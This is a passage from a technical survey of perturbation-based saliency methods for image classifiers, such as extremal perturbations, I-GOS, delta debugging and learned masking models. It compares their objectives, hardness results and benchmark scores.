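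$$m_a = \underset{m \in \mathcal{M}}{\operatorname{argmax}} \; S_c(m) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i m_i = a\,n$$

where $S_c(m)$ is the class score for the edited image, $n$ is the number of pixels, $a$ is the fraction of the image to keep, and $\mathcal{M}$ is a set of smooth masks. The solution is an extremal perturbation. In the deletion form, $a$ is the fraction removed and the search minimises the score. Fong and colleagues use the score before softmax, so evidence for rival classes does not affect it in the way it affects a probability.

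Gradient descent needs a differentiable form of the area constraint. Fong and colleagues sort the mask values from lowest to highest and compare them with a template of zeros followed by ones, where the fraction of ones equals the target area. The penalty is the sum of squared differences.

For a mask of five cells with a target of 40%, the template is (0, 0, 0, 1, 1). If the sorted mask values are (0, 0.1, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9), the penalty is 0.01 + 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.42. A mask with 0.4 in every cell has the right total area, but its penalty is 1.20. So the penalty controls the area and pushes each value towards 0 or 1, where it has a clear meaning. It doesn't affect where the kept cells are, because sorting discards their positions. The objective again has a weight, but Fong and colleagues make it as large as the numerical calculation allows, so the constraint holds almost exactly and the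 precise weight hardly matters.

The masks also have to be smooth, and ordinary smoothing conflicts with the aim of keeping values near 0 or 1. If one cell is 1 and its neighbours are 0, averaging with weights 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 leaves only 0.5 at the centre. Fong and colleagues instead use what they call max-convolution:

$$m(u) = \max_{v} \; k(u - v)\,\bar{m}(v)$$

Each cell of an underlying mask $\bar{m}$ is multiplied by a kernel $k$ that is 1 at its centre and falls off with distance, and each pixel $u$ takes the largest of the values that reach it. With kernel values of 0.5, 1 and 0.5, a single cell of value 1 surrounded by zeros becomes 0.5, 1, 0.5, so its centre stays fully kept. The result provably never changes more steeply than the kernel does. In practice, a smooth approximation replaces the maximum, because a true maximum passes a gradient to only one cell.

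To find the smallest sufficient region, the method repeats the search for 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80% of the image and takes the smallest area at which the class score is at least as high as for the full image. A small region can meet this threshold because removing distracting content can raise the score. In a photograph of a porcupine, keeping about 15% of the image gave a higher score than the whole image. Removing a region of about 20% lowered the score about as much as blurring everything, so in this photograph a destroying region did not have to be much larger than the sufficient one.

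According to Fong and colleagues, an extremal mask describes a family of edits, since it shows that no smaller mask produces an equally high score. This holds only for masks in the smooth set $\mathcal{M}$, and only if the optimiser found the best mask at each smaller area, which gradient descent can't guarantee. The result also depends on which areas are tried. If 10% of the image is too little and the next area tried, 20%, is enough, the method returns 20% even when 11% would do.

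Their main experiments use the preservation form, so most of the published evidence concerns sufficient regions rather than destroying ones. In 2017, Fong and Vedaldi had preferred how the deletion masks looked. They argued that there is always some evidence to remove, but that when the network barely recognises the object, it may be hard to raise the score without creating artefacts.

For the pointing game, Fong and colleagues ran the search at four mask areas per image, added up the masks and smoothed the sum, because a mask of zeros and ones has no single highest point. The table gives the percentage of hits. RISE averages thousands of random masks, weighted by the score each one produces, and Grad-CAM combines the outputs of a late convolutional layer, weighted by their gradients. Contrastive excitation backprop is the version of Zhang and colleagues' method that highlights the most distinctive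 part of an object.

| Method | VOC07, VGG16 | VOC07, ResNet50 | COCO, VGG16 | COCO, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 69.6 | 69.6 | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| Gradient | 76.3 | 72.3 | 37.7 | 35.0 |
| Contrastive excitation backprop | 79.9 | 90.7 | 49.7 | 58.5 |
| RISE | 86.9 | 86.4 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6 | 90.4 | 54.2 | 57.3 |
| Extremal perturbations | 88.0 | 88.9 | 51.5 | 56.5 |

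Extremal perturbations came first in one column, second in another and third in the other two. Grad-CAM did better in three of the four columns and needs only one backward pass, while the mask search takes 1,600 steps for each area.

Fong and colleagues also tested whether the score rises with the area of the best mask. For 98.45% of ImageNet's validation images, a larger extremal mask never scored lower than a smaller one, as long as both were below the smallest sufficient area. This result is much weaker than the overlap proof's assumption that adding any part of the image to any other never lowers the score, because the test compares only the best masks found at a few areas. If it used the six areas listed above, an image for which 5% or 10% was sufficient passed automatically, because there were no two smaller areas to compare.

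### Nested masks and closed curves

Sarpong and Commey say that fixing the area avoids the sensitivity to $\lambda$. Singh and Namboodiri (2024), in *Saliency as a Schedule*, reply in effect that the user must then choose an area that suits the dataset. In the pointing game, Fong and colleagues did use smaller areas for COCO than for VOC07, because COCO's objects are smaller.

Singh and Namboodiri optimise a ranking of the pixels. From a single importance map they make 20 masks with evenly spaced areas, each containing all the smaller ones. The deletion loss is the sum of the class scores after each masked region is removed. Top-ranked pixels are missing from almost all of the edited images, so ranking the important pixels first lowers the loss, and the method needs no size penalty.

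Ranking the units assumes that the best small region lies inside the best larger one. Suppose removing A alone lowers the score a little, removing B or C alone does nothing, and removing B and C together destroys the answer. The best single unit is then A and the best pair is B and C, so no single ranking can have A first and B and C as its top two. Singh and Namboodiri report better scores than four gradient-based methods in 15 of 18 comparisons on small images, but they compare their maps with extremal perturbations and other optimised masks only by eye.

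Other recent work keeps the single region and describes it with far fewer numbers. Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues (2025), in *Extremal Contours*, draw one closed curve around a movable centre. The distance from the centre to the curve in direction $\theta$ is an average radius plus a few waves:

$$r(\theta) = r_0 + \operatorname{Re} \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k e^{ik\theta}$$

With $K = 5$, 13 numbers describe the centre, radius and waves, compared with 784 for the 2017 mask. The region is always in one piece and has a smooth edge, which makes it hard for the optimiser to produce artefacts. When Karimzadeh and colleagues started the search from nine different positions in an image, it ended on the same object each time.

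They compared the curves with the 2019 smooth masks on 100 images from ImageNet and 100 from COCO, using two networks. On COCO with ResNet50, 60% of the curve's map lay inside the outlines people drew around the objects, compared with 51% for the smooth masks. On ImageNet with the same network, the smooth masks scored higher, at 81% compared with 78%. The confidence intervals overlap in both cases.

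The evidence that the curves reflect what the network uses is weaker. Faithfulness, which measures whether the marked areas are the ones whose removal changes the prediction, was 0.050 for the curves on ResNet50 and 0.091 for the smooth masks. For DINO, the other network, the curves scored 0.045 in the main results but −0.033 in the appendix, with an interval that includes zero.

A curve of this kind can't represent a ring or a deeply notched shape, and it fits long thin objects badly. It also encloses whatever lies between the parts that matter. It takes 8.6 seconds per image, compared with 6.1 for the smooth masks. Karimzadeh and colleagues optimise several curves at once to cover several objects.

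Their objective rewards a region for being both sufficient and destroying, and measures the effect on the network's internal description of the image rather than on a class score. *Learning Fourier shapes to probe the geometric world of deep neural networks* (2025) uses the same kind of wave-based outline but stays closer to the original pair of problems, searching separately for the smallest region that preserves the class and the smallest region whose occlusion causes a misclassification.

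### Poor local solutions

Gradient descent stops at a local optimum, a mask that no small change improves, even if a very different mask would be much better. *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients* (Qi, Khorram and Li, 2019) shows two cases where this seems to have happened to the 2017 method. In a picture labelled "yawl", a kind of sailing boat, the mask ended up on a person, and in a picture of an impala it ended up on grass.

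Their method, I-GOS, uses something that is known before the search begins. The output for the class is close to its minimum when the whole image is replaced by the baseline, that is, when every mask value is 0. This isn't an acceptable solution, because it removes everything, but it shows in which direction the output falls. I-GOS therefore replaces the slope of the output at the current mask with an average of slopes along the straight line from the baseline to that mask:

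$$g_i(m) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{s=1}^{N} \frac{\partial}{\partial m_i} f\left(\frac{s}{N}\, m\right)$$

with $N$ usually 20. Such averages are called integrated gradients. The slopes of the size and smoothness penalties stay as they were.

The photograph with two mugs shows why this can help. Let $a$ and $b$ now be the mask values of the two mugs, with an output of $\min(1, a + b)$. When both values are 1, the ordinary gradient is zero, so the size penalty keeps them at 1 and the search never starts. Along the line from the baseline, the values are $ta$ and $tb$, with $t$ running from 0 to 1. The slope with respect to each mask value is $t$ below $t = 0.5$, where the sum is less than 1, and zero above it. The average slope over the whole line is 0.125 for each mug, so both mask values fall if the size penalty per mug is below 0.125. The starting disc of 2017 would also avoid the problem if it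 covered both mugs.

Each averaged gradient takes 20 passes through the network, so I-GOS is designed to need few steps. It tries a large step first and shortens it until the objective improves enough. On ResNet50 it converged after 13 steps on average and took about 6 seconds per image, while the 2017 method took 14 to 17 seconds with up to 500 steps.

The 2017 search, which used plain gradient descent, missed masks that score better on its own objective. The best evidence comes from Qi and colleagues, who compared it with I-GOS on VGG19 with 28 by 28 masks at three penalty settings. Both methods try to minimise the same objective, and I-GOS reached final values of 0.224, 0.374 and 0.610, compared with 0.335, 0.486 and 0.679 for plain gradient descent. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the averaged gradients, because I-GOS also chooses its step sizes differently and adds random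 noise to the image.

Qi and colleagues also measured how the class probability changes as pixels are removed in order of importance. The deletion score is the average probability during this process, so a low score means the probability falls quickly. The insertion score is the average probability as pixels are added to a blurred image in the same order, so a high score is better. On 5,000 ImageNet images with VGG19, again with 28 by 28 masks, I-GOS improved the deletion score from 0.106 to 0.090 and the insertion score from 0.534 to 0.570.

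I-GOS has no proof of convergence, and Qi and colleagues sometimes saw it stop at a local optimum. It usually did badly when the network's confidence was below 0.01 or its prediction was wrong.

In a retrospective on this line of work, Li (2021), in *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers*, reports that I-GOS tended to break up important features without covering them. Removing such a region destroyed the answer, but the region was not enough for a confident prediction when kept alone. *iGOS++* (2020) therefore optimises for both tests. It uses one mask $m^d$ for deletion and another $m^s$ for sufficiency, multiplies them to get the final mask $m$, and minimises

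$$f(m^d) - f(1 - m^s) + f(m) - f(1 - m)$$

plus penalties for size and roughness. Since $m$ is 0 on the chosen region, $1 - m$ keeps only that region. A pixel that is 0 in either mask is 0 in the product, so the final region combines the two. According to Li, this raised the insertion score from 66% to 73% for 7 by 7 masks and from 59% to 72% for finer ones.

Li's group applied iGOS++ to a network trained on more than 10,000 chest X-rays to recognise COVID-19. Some of the masks fell on printed characters in a corner of the image, which suggested that the network was using them. As in the spoon example, a separate edit confirmed this. When the group blurred the chest and left the character intact, the network still predicted COVID-19. Removing such characters from the data made the classifiers work substantially better on new images. Grad-CAM's map was too coarse to reveal the problem and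 highlighted only the chest in general.

*Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (Xing, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) extends iGOS++ to models that answer questions about pictures in free text. Such an answer has no single class probability to suppress, because its probability is a product over tokens, the words or pieces of words that the model produces one at a time. Many of these tokens hardly depend on the picture. Once a model has begun the name "Leonardo da Vinci", for example, the remaining pieces are predictable even from a fully blurred image. Xing and colleagues therefore keep only the tokens whose probability falls sharply when the picture is blurred, and use the sum of their log-probabilities as the score.

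They also replaced the two masks of iGOS++ with one, and added a penalty that makes the problem smoother at first and then fades, to reduce the risk of a poor local solution. On LLaVA-1.5, separate masks still scored slightly better in most tests, but took 19.1 seconds per sample, compared with 7.4 for the single mask. On all three models, the single mask had better deletion and insertion scores than the other methods compared. These results cover only questions for which the picture clearly mattered for all the models, which made up between 34% and 47% of the three main test sets.

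When asked for the colour of a flower, one model answered "yellow", and the mask showed that it had used the pistil and not the petals. In other cases, models answered correctly while the mask lay on a region that seemed irrelevant to a human observer.

Even the improved optimisers can miss small regions. Li compared I-GOS with Shitole and colleagues' direct search over a 7 by 7 grid on 5,000 ImageNet images, and the direct search found small sufficient regions for clearly more of them. Li attributes this to the many local optima of the mask problem, and thinks gradient-based masks are now mainly useful at high resolution, where they can pick out details as small as a printed letter on an X-ray.

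## Searching over discrete regions

A direct search, like the one Li compared with I-GOS, cuts the input into patches, segments or words and treats each one as either fully present or fully removed. It needs only the classifier's output, so it also works on models whose internals are hidden. But without a gradient, each run of the classifier tests only one region.

With 49 patches there are $2^{49}$, or about 5.6 × 10¹⁴, possible regions. At 1,000 runs per second, testing them all would take almost 18,000 years. The 28 by 28 grid of the deletion game has 784 cells and about 10²³⁶ possible regions.

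Checking only small regions takes far fewer runs. A grid of 49 patches has 49 single patches, 1,176 pairs and 18,424 triples, so 19,649 runs will show whether any region of up to three patches destroys the answer. If none does, the smallest destroying region for that grid and baseline has at least four patches. Checking every region of up to five patches takes about 2.1 million runs, and up to ten about 11 billion. In *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data*, Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2019) looked for the smallest set of words or other features whose removal changes a label, but rejected this strategy because their data had thousands of features.

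### How hard the problem is

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) studies neural networks whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. It proves that deciding whether flipping at most $k$ inputs can change the output is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest in it. No algorithm can solve every case of such a problem quickly unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

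The proof uses a puzzle called vertex cover, in which some points are joined by lines and the task is to pick as few points as possible so that every line has at least one end picked. In the image version, each point is a patch, each line is a pair of patches, and the classifier keeps its label as long as both patches of some pair are visible. Destroying the label means removing at least one patch from every pair, so the smallest destroying region is the solution to the puzzle. Barceló and colleagues show that neural networks can compute rules of this kind, so a fast method that worked for every network would also solve vertex cover. In the proof, each input can take only one other value, which acts as a fixed baseline, so the result holds for removal as well as for freely chosen replacements.

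The problem is easy for a linear classifier. The search ranks the inputs by how strongly each supports the answer, then flips them one by one, starting with the strongest, until the answer changes.

Finding the smallest sufficient region is harder still if the label has to stay the same under every possible replacement of the rest of the image, because even checking one candidate is then difficult. A fixed baseline removes that difficulty, but Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, proved that the problem remains NP-complete. They also proved that, unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee a region within a factor of $n^{1-\epsilon}$ of the smallest, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $\epsilon$ is any positive number. Returning the whole image is always within a factor of $n$, so no fast method can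 guarantee a much better result than that. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, had already proved the same limit for sets of inputs that preserve the answer with a given probability when the rest are random.

Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) proved in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that, unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee a destroying region within any bounded factor of the smallest size, even with a single fixed replacement. Their theorem does not assume that replacing the whole input changes the label. Replacing a whole photograph nearly always does change it, and the whole image is then a destroying region at most $n$ times the size of the smallest.

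All these results describe the worst case. The proofs use networks built to encode a puzzle, and the problem may be easier for a network trained on photographs. Bassan, Eliav and Gur point out that the theorems do not directly limit the running time of approximate methods.

### Smallest and irreducible regions

Most methods settle for an irreducible region, meaning that putting back any single part restores the answer. One way to find such a region is to remove everything, then put the parts back one at a time, taking a part out again whenever it restores the answer.

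The result can depend on the order in which the search restores patches. In the earlier example, the classifier needs A and at least one of B and C. If the search restores A first, it can't restore B or C, so it returns B and C. If it restores B and C first, it returns A alone. If the classifier needed A and any one of the other 48 patches in a grid, the search would return a region of either one patch or 48, depending on the order.

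A region can also pass the single-part test and still contain unnecessary parts. Suppose a rival class wins when patch A is removed, but only if patches B and C are both visible. Removing A alone then destroys the original answer. Removing A and either B or C weakens the rival and brings the original answer back, and removing all three destroys it again because no evidence is left. Once all three are removed, restoring any one of them brings the answer back, so the region passes the test even though removing A was enough. This can happen only when revealing more of the image sometimes lowers the score. Bassan, Huang and Katz proved that one-at-a-time searches for explanations of single predictions can fail in this way.

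### Greedy removal

In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) used a greedy search on a network that recognises 205 kinds of scene. They cut each image into segments and repeatedly removed the segment that lowered the correct class's score least, until the network got the scene wrong. For 49 segments, this takes at most 1,225 runs of the network, because each step tests only the remaining segments.

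They repeated the search on images in which people had outlined every object. In bedrooms, the bed remained in 87% of cases, the wall in 28% and the window in 21%. In bookstores, the bookcase remained in 96%. What remained in each image was an approximate sufficient region, so the figures show that the network can usually recognise a bedroom from a region that includes the bed, but not how often removing the bed alone would change the label.

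To find a destroying region, the search removes the most important segment at each step and returns the segments it removed. *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual* (Vermeire and Martens, 2020) describes a search of this kind, SEDC, adapted from a method for documents. At each step, SEDC takes the set of segments whose removal has lowered the score most so far and tries adding each remaining segment to it. It stops when the label changes. It keeps the other sets it has tried, so it can go back to a smaller one if removing that set lowered the score more. In one photograph labelled "warplane", removing the segments it found changed the label to "wing".

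A greedy search also fails on the case where a single ranking of pixels failed. Removing A alone lowers the score a little, but the answer doesn't change until B and C are both removed. The search removes A first and then has to remove B and C as well, so it returns three patches when two would be enough.

Vermeire and Martens note that their search guarantees irreducible regions only for linear models. For other models, they suggest testing every subset of the region the search returns, which would find B and C in this example. But this check cannot find a smaller region that lies partly outside the returned one.

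Ramon and colleagues tested SEDC on 13 sets of text and behavioural data. It was usually faster than the alternatives, but for some nonlinear models it failed to find any set that changed the label. They suggest a method that starts with LIME, which fits a linear model to the outputs for many randomly edited copies of the input. The method then removes features in order of their weight in that linear model until the label changes. Its running time was more predictable, and it found reasonable, though not always optimal, sets.

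The photograph with two mugs shows another weakness of starting from the full image. When either mug is enough for the answer, removing one has no effect, so the first step has no basis for choosing a mug over a piece of background. A search that starts with everything removed and puts pieces back avoids this problem. It can put back the background without restoring the answer, but it can't put back either mug, so it ends with only the two mugs removed.

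### Delta debugging

When a large file crashes a program, delta debugging (Zeller and Hildebrandt, 2002) helps find the part responsible by cutting the file down, discarding big pieces first. *DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to image classifiers, with the predicted label in place of the crash.

The procedure divides the units into two groups and removes each group in turn. If the label survives, it discards that group and starts again with the rest. If neither group can go, it divides the units more finely, down to single units if necessary. Khadka and colleagues give an example with eight units of which only 2 and 4 are needed:

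1. Removing units 1 to 4 changes the label, but removing 5 to 8 doesn't, so 5 to 8 go.
2. Neither half of the remaining four can go, so the procedure tests single units and discards 1.
3. Of units 2, 3 and 4, neither {2, 3} nor {4} can go, so it tests single units again and discards 3.
4. Removing either 2 or 4 changes the label, so the search stops.

This takes 11 tests, more than the eight needed to try each unit once. The method saves tests when only a few of many units matter. If one unit in 1,024 is enough, repeated halving finds it in about 20 tests. In the worst case, the number of tests grows with the square of the number of units.

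DD-CAM searches for a set of units that is sufficient to preserve the model's prediction. A similar search could find a destroying region by starting with a set of removed units and restoring a whole group whenever the prediction stays destroyed without removing that group. Both searches guarantee only that no single unit can be dropped from the final set, so that set may not be the smallest.

DD-CAM also works on units inside the network rather than parts of the picture. In convolutional networks, the units are feature maps, each the output of one filter across the whole image. In vision transformers, which split the image into patches, they are the lists of numbers that represent the patches just before the last block of layers. By then, each list contains information from other patches. Setting a unit to zero is therefore not the same as covering one place in the picture. To get a saliency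 map, DD-CAM averages the selected units, weighted by how much the score falls when each one is removed.

For networks such as ResNet50, whose last layer adds up the contributions of the feature maps, Khadka and colleagues test each map once, one at a time. They claim the same guarantee for this shortcut, but the guarantee can fail when some maps count against the label. Suppose three maps each add 1 to the label's lead over its rival and a fourth subtracts 2.5, so the lead is 0.5. If the procedure tests the three first, it keeps them all, because removing any one would make the lead negative. It then removes the fourth, which raises the lead to 3. Any two of the remaining maps could now be removed too, but the procedure doesn't test them again.

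On 2,000 ImageNet images and eight networks, DD-CAM scored best in 15 of 18 comparisons with Grad-CAM and similar methods. On the measure closest to a destroying test, the average loss of confidence after masking the highlighted area, DD-CAM came first in all three groups of networks, but never by more than 0.005. Its advantage was clearer on 1,000 chest X-rays on which radiologists had drawn boxes. DD-CAM's map and the box overlapped on 26% of the area they covered together, compared with 18% for the next best method. DD-CAM took an average of 1.5 to 1.9 seconds per image, while Grad-CAM took less than 0.05.

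### Search methods on an equal budget

Hase, Xie and Bansal compared search methods on six text datasets in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. To explain one prediction, they generally allowed each method 1,000 forward and backward passes in total through the model. One of their two measures, comprehensiveness, is the fall in confidence after removing the selected words, averaged over selections of 5, 10, 20 and 50% of the text. It corresponds to searching for a destroying region whose size is fixed in advance. For the other measure, sufficiency, they kept the selected words and removed the rest.

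Only their parallel local search consistently beat random search. It starts from ten random selections and changes each one slightly at every step, keeping a change only if the result improves. Random search tries many selections and returns the best. The table shows comprehensiveness, in percentage points, for ordinarily trained BERT models on five of the datasets. Higher values are better.

| Method | SNLI | BoolQ | Evidence Inference | FEVER | MultiRC |
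|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel local search | 88.0 | 72.8 | 56.3 | 37.7 | 40.0 |
| Random search | 87.4 | 55.8 | 42.8 | 32.5 | 35.3 |
| LIME | 82.2 | 52.0 | 47.6 | 33.9 | 39.8 |
| Gradient search | 53.2 | 30.0 | 31.7 | 19.3 | 20.2 |

The gain over random search ranged from less than 1 point on SNLI to 17 on BoolQ. On MultiRC, the lead over LIME was far smaller than the statistical uncertainty, and LIME did better when Hase and colleagues used models also trained on texts with missing words.

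Gradient search did worse than random search on both measures, on all five datasets and with both kinds of model. Gradient search follows Fong and Vedaldi's idea but samples a set of whole words at each step, so the result may not carry over to smooth masks on images. Still, it shows that random search is a demanding baseline that new methods should have to beat.

### Methods with guarantees

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove a statement about every input in a given range. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) uses one to find a sufficient set of pixels. When these pixels are held fixed, the label provably stays the same under every change to the other pixels within a chosen radius. The search starts with all the pixels and drops one whenever the verifier can prove that the rest are still sufficient.

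In their small example, a network has three inputs with values 0, 1 and 1, and its two class scores are 15 and 46. When they fix the second and third inputs and let the first vary between 0 and 1, the lower score stays between 15 and 22 and the higher one between 46 and 55, so the two fixed inputs are sufficient to determine the predicted class.

To save time, the method first runs the verifier on a smaller network, made by merging neurons that behave alike and tracking the error this could cause. A set that is provably sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. If the proof fails, the set may still be sufficient, so the method gradually enlarges the network until the explanation stops shrinking. The final set is irreducible but not necessarily the smallest. With a small radius, the guarantee also doesn't cover removing pixels, because a pixel can become slightly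 darker but not black.

Methods that find the smallest sufficient set need a simpler model. In a neural additive model, a separate small network processes each input and the model adds up the results. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) compares the smallest set with an irreducible one for such a model. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) report in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* that, because the inputs don't interact, the number of verifier runs needed to find the smallest set grows in proportion to the number of inputs.

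Refaeli and colleagues extend this to models whose parts each take several inputs. They prove that finding the smallest sufficient set is then, in general, as hard as for ordinary neural networks, even when each part takes at most a fixed number of inputs. If the parts overlap little, their method still finds the smallest sufficient set. Otherwise, it finds the smallest set that meets a stricter condition, which is that the set must remain sufficient even when a shared input can take a different value in each part.

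In their example, two parts share an input that can be 0 or 1. One part contributes −2 when the input is 0 and 3 when it is 1, and the other contributes 3 and −2. The total is 1 either way, so the shared input can't change the label. The stricter condition lets the input take a different value in each part, so both parts can contribute −2, for a total of −4. The explanation then has to include the shared input. That explanation is still sufficient in the ordinary sense, but larger than necessary.

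These methods all look for sufficient sets, but such sets also limit how small a destroying region can be. If revealing more of the image never lowers the score, a destroying region must overlap every sufficient set. Shitole and colleagues found images with two sufficient regions that share no patch, so under that assumption the smallest destroying region in those images has at least two patches.

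## Training a second network to predict the mask

The searches described so far start over for each picture. Dabkowski and Gal instead trained a second neural network, a masking model, which takes a picture and outputs a mask in a single pass. They used gradient descent only during training, to adjust the masking model's constants until its masks scored well on average over many pictures.

Their model processes more than 100 images a second. At that rate it would mask ImageNet's 50,000 validation images in about eight minutes. The 2017 deletion game takes 14 to 17 seconds per image, so it would need eight to ten days. Newer per-image methods can take even more steps, such as the one in *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), which runs 2,000 for each image.

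Dabkowski and Gal also wanted to avoid fitting the mask too closely to one image. A mask optimised for a single image can exploit details that have little to do with how the classifier usually works. Preventing this takes a strong smoothness penalty, which blurs the mask. A masking model uses the same parameters for every image, so a trick that works on only one hardly improves its average score. The model could still learn masks that fool the classifier, but Dabkowski and Gal found that this was difficult in practice.

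The masking model must be trained before it can explain any predictions. Training used 250,000 images, and each classifier needed its own masking model. Sarpong and Commey add that the masking model's own validity needs checking.

### The four-term objective

Dabkowski and Gal's objective rewards a region for being both sufficient and destroying. As before, $f(m)$ is the probability of the class when the region is gone, so $f(1-m)$ is the probability when only the region is visible. The masking model learns to minimise

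$$\lambda_1 \mathrm{TV}(m) + \lambda_2 A(m) - \log f(1-m) + \lambda_3 f(m)^{\lambda_4}$$

The total variation $\mathrm{TV}(m)$ is the sum of squared differences between neighbouring mask values, and $A(m)$ is the fraction of the image inside the region. These two terms keep the region smooth and small. The third term rewards regions that are sufficient for the classification. It is 0.11 if the classifier gives the class a probability of 0.9 when shown only the region, and 4.6 if it gives 0.01. The last term penalises any probability the classifier still gives the class after the region is removed.

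The paper sets $\lambda_3$ to 5 and the exponent $\lambda_4$ to 0.3. The exponent matters most when the probability is already low. Reducing the probability from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers the last term by 0.63, compared with 0.045 if the exponent were 1. Like the deletion game, this objective keeps rewarding removal long after the classifier has stopped giving its original answer.

The paper lists the other two weights as 10 for smoothness and 0.001 for area, which is probably the wrong way round. The model draws its mask on a 56 by 56 grid. A sharp-edged square 20 cells wide has a total variation of 80, so a weight of 10 would add 800 to the objective, far more than any reduction in the last two terms could offset. With the weights swapped, the edge adds 0.08 and the area 1.3, which is in proportion to the other terms.

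### The class selector and the fake labels

The masking model is a U-Net, a network that shrinks the image to a coarse summary and then enlarges it in steps, adding finer detail from the shrinking half at each step. The shrinking half is a ResNet50 already trained on ImageNet, and its weights stay fixed. It turns the image into a 7 by 7 grid, with a list of numbers $X_{ij}$ describing each cell.

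The user also tells the model which class to explain. Each class $s$ has a learned list of numbers $C_s$, and the model multiplies the description of each place by

$$\sigma(X_{ij} \cdot C_s)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If a place looks like part of a beagle, this factor should be near 1 for "beagle" and near 0 for "desk". A request for "desk" therefore dims the dog before the model starts on the outline. Three enlargement steps then bring the grid to 56 by 56, and interpolation brings the mask to full size.

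At first the class selector had no effect. Dabkowski and Gal always supplied the true label during training, and the model learned to ignore it and mark the dominant object. So they supplied a fake class in 30% of cases and applied only the area term of the loss to those cases. Marking nothing minimizes that term, and the model needs the selector to distinguish these cases from the others. After this training, the model marked nothing when the selector was set to "Irish setter" and the picture didn't contain one.

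The fake-label cases don't use the classifier. They train the masking model to mark nothing for a class that isn't in the picture, even though the classifier may respond to parts of the picture as evidence for that class. For example, a classifier that detects polar bears by their snow would respond strongly to an empty snowfield, but this training pushes the masking model to mark none of the snow.

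Dabkowski and Gal also draw a new baseline every time they edit an image. Half the time it is a heavily blurred copy of the image, and otherwise a random colour with added noise. If the baseline were always green, for example, the masking model could learn to raise the probability of another class by putting green where it suggests grass. With a random baseline, the model can't rely on what the removed area will look like. Dabkowski and Gal report that random baselines greatly improved the masks, but give no figures.

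### The saliency metric

To compare methods, Dabkowski and Gal proposed a saliency metric. They draw the tightest rectangle around the marked region, crop the image to it, stretch the crop to the classifier's input size and record the probability $p$ of the class. If the crop covers a fraction $a$ of the image, the score is

$$s(a, p) = \log(\max(a, 0.05)) - \log(p)$$

and lower is better. A crop of a quarter of the image that the classifier recognises with a probability of 0.8 scores −1.16. If the probability is only 0.1, the score is 0.92. Crops smaller than 5% of the image count as 5%, which keeps the score stable for very small regions.

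The classifier receives a crop rather than a masked image, so patterns in the mask can't influence the score. But the metric tests only whether the crop is sufficient for the prediction. In the photograph with two mugs, a tight box around one mug would score well, even though removing that mug leaves the answer unchanged.

On GoogLeNet, the masking model scored 0.318 on average, close to the 0.284 for boxes that people had drawn around the objects. Gradient maps scored 0.451, a centred box covering half the image 0.645, and the whole image 1.366. Halving the area alone lowers the score by 0.693, which accounts for almost all of the centred box's advantage over the whole image.

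The masking model's localisation error on GoogLeNet was 36.9%, compared with 43.1% for Fong and Vedaldi's per-image masks and 46.3% for the centred box. Masking models trained on other classifiers had errors of 36.7% with ResNet50 and 39.8% with AlexNet, an older and less accurate network.

These figures don't show how much of the improvement comes from training a masking model, because the new objective also rewards sufficiency, which the deletion game doesn't. The masking model also contains a ResNet50 already trained to recognise ImageNet's objects, whichever classifier it was meant to explain. On CIFAR-10, which has much smaller pictures, Dabkowski and Gal trained a masking model from scratch and still got masks a person could interpret, but they didn't measure localisation there.

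### Masks for every possible classifier

Dabkowski and Gal keep the classifier fixed. Żołna and colleagues train it alongside the masking model because they want a map that doesn't depend on one classifier. In each round, the classifier first takes a small training step on ordinary images and on the same images with the marked region removed. The masking model then takes a step that makes a classifier less certain about the masked images. Half the time that classifier is the latest version, and otherwise it is an earlier one from a stored pool.

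Suppose the classifier recognises dogs by their faces. The masking model learns to remove the faces, so the classifier trains on dogs without faces and begins to use paws and fur. The masking model then has to remove those as well. The classifier also trains on ordinary images so that it doesn't get worse at classifying them.

Żołna and colleagues measure uncertainty by the entropy of the prediction:

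$$H = -\sum_k P_k \log P_k$$

Entropy is highest when all classes are equally likely. A mask trained only to lower the probability of the right class can change the prediction from one breed of dog to another. If the probabilities of three breeds go from 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 to 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05, the first breed's probability has dropped sharply, but the entropy is still 0.39. To reach the maximum of 1.10, the mask has to remove the evidence for all three breeds.

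This method had a localisation error of 36.1% on ImageNet, compared with 53.5% for the same masking model trained against a fixed classifier. Many of the masks trained against the fixed classifier fooled it without removing the object. Keeping a pool of earlier classifiers made little difference, since using only the latest one gave an error of 36.5%.

The lower error doesn't make these maps better explanations of a given model's answer. Applied to the polar bear classifier that detects snow, the method would train it on pictures without snow until it used the bear, and the final mask would cover both bear and snow. That mask wouldn't show whether the original classifier relied on snow.

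In another experiment, Żołna and colleagues trained both networks without 50 of the classes. The localisation error on those classes was 36.7%, no worse than the 37.4% over all classes. The classifier had no labels for these objects, so the maps that located them can't show how it recognised them. The maps are closer to the output of a general object finder.

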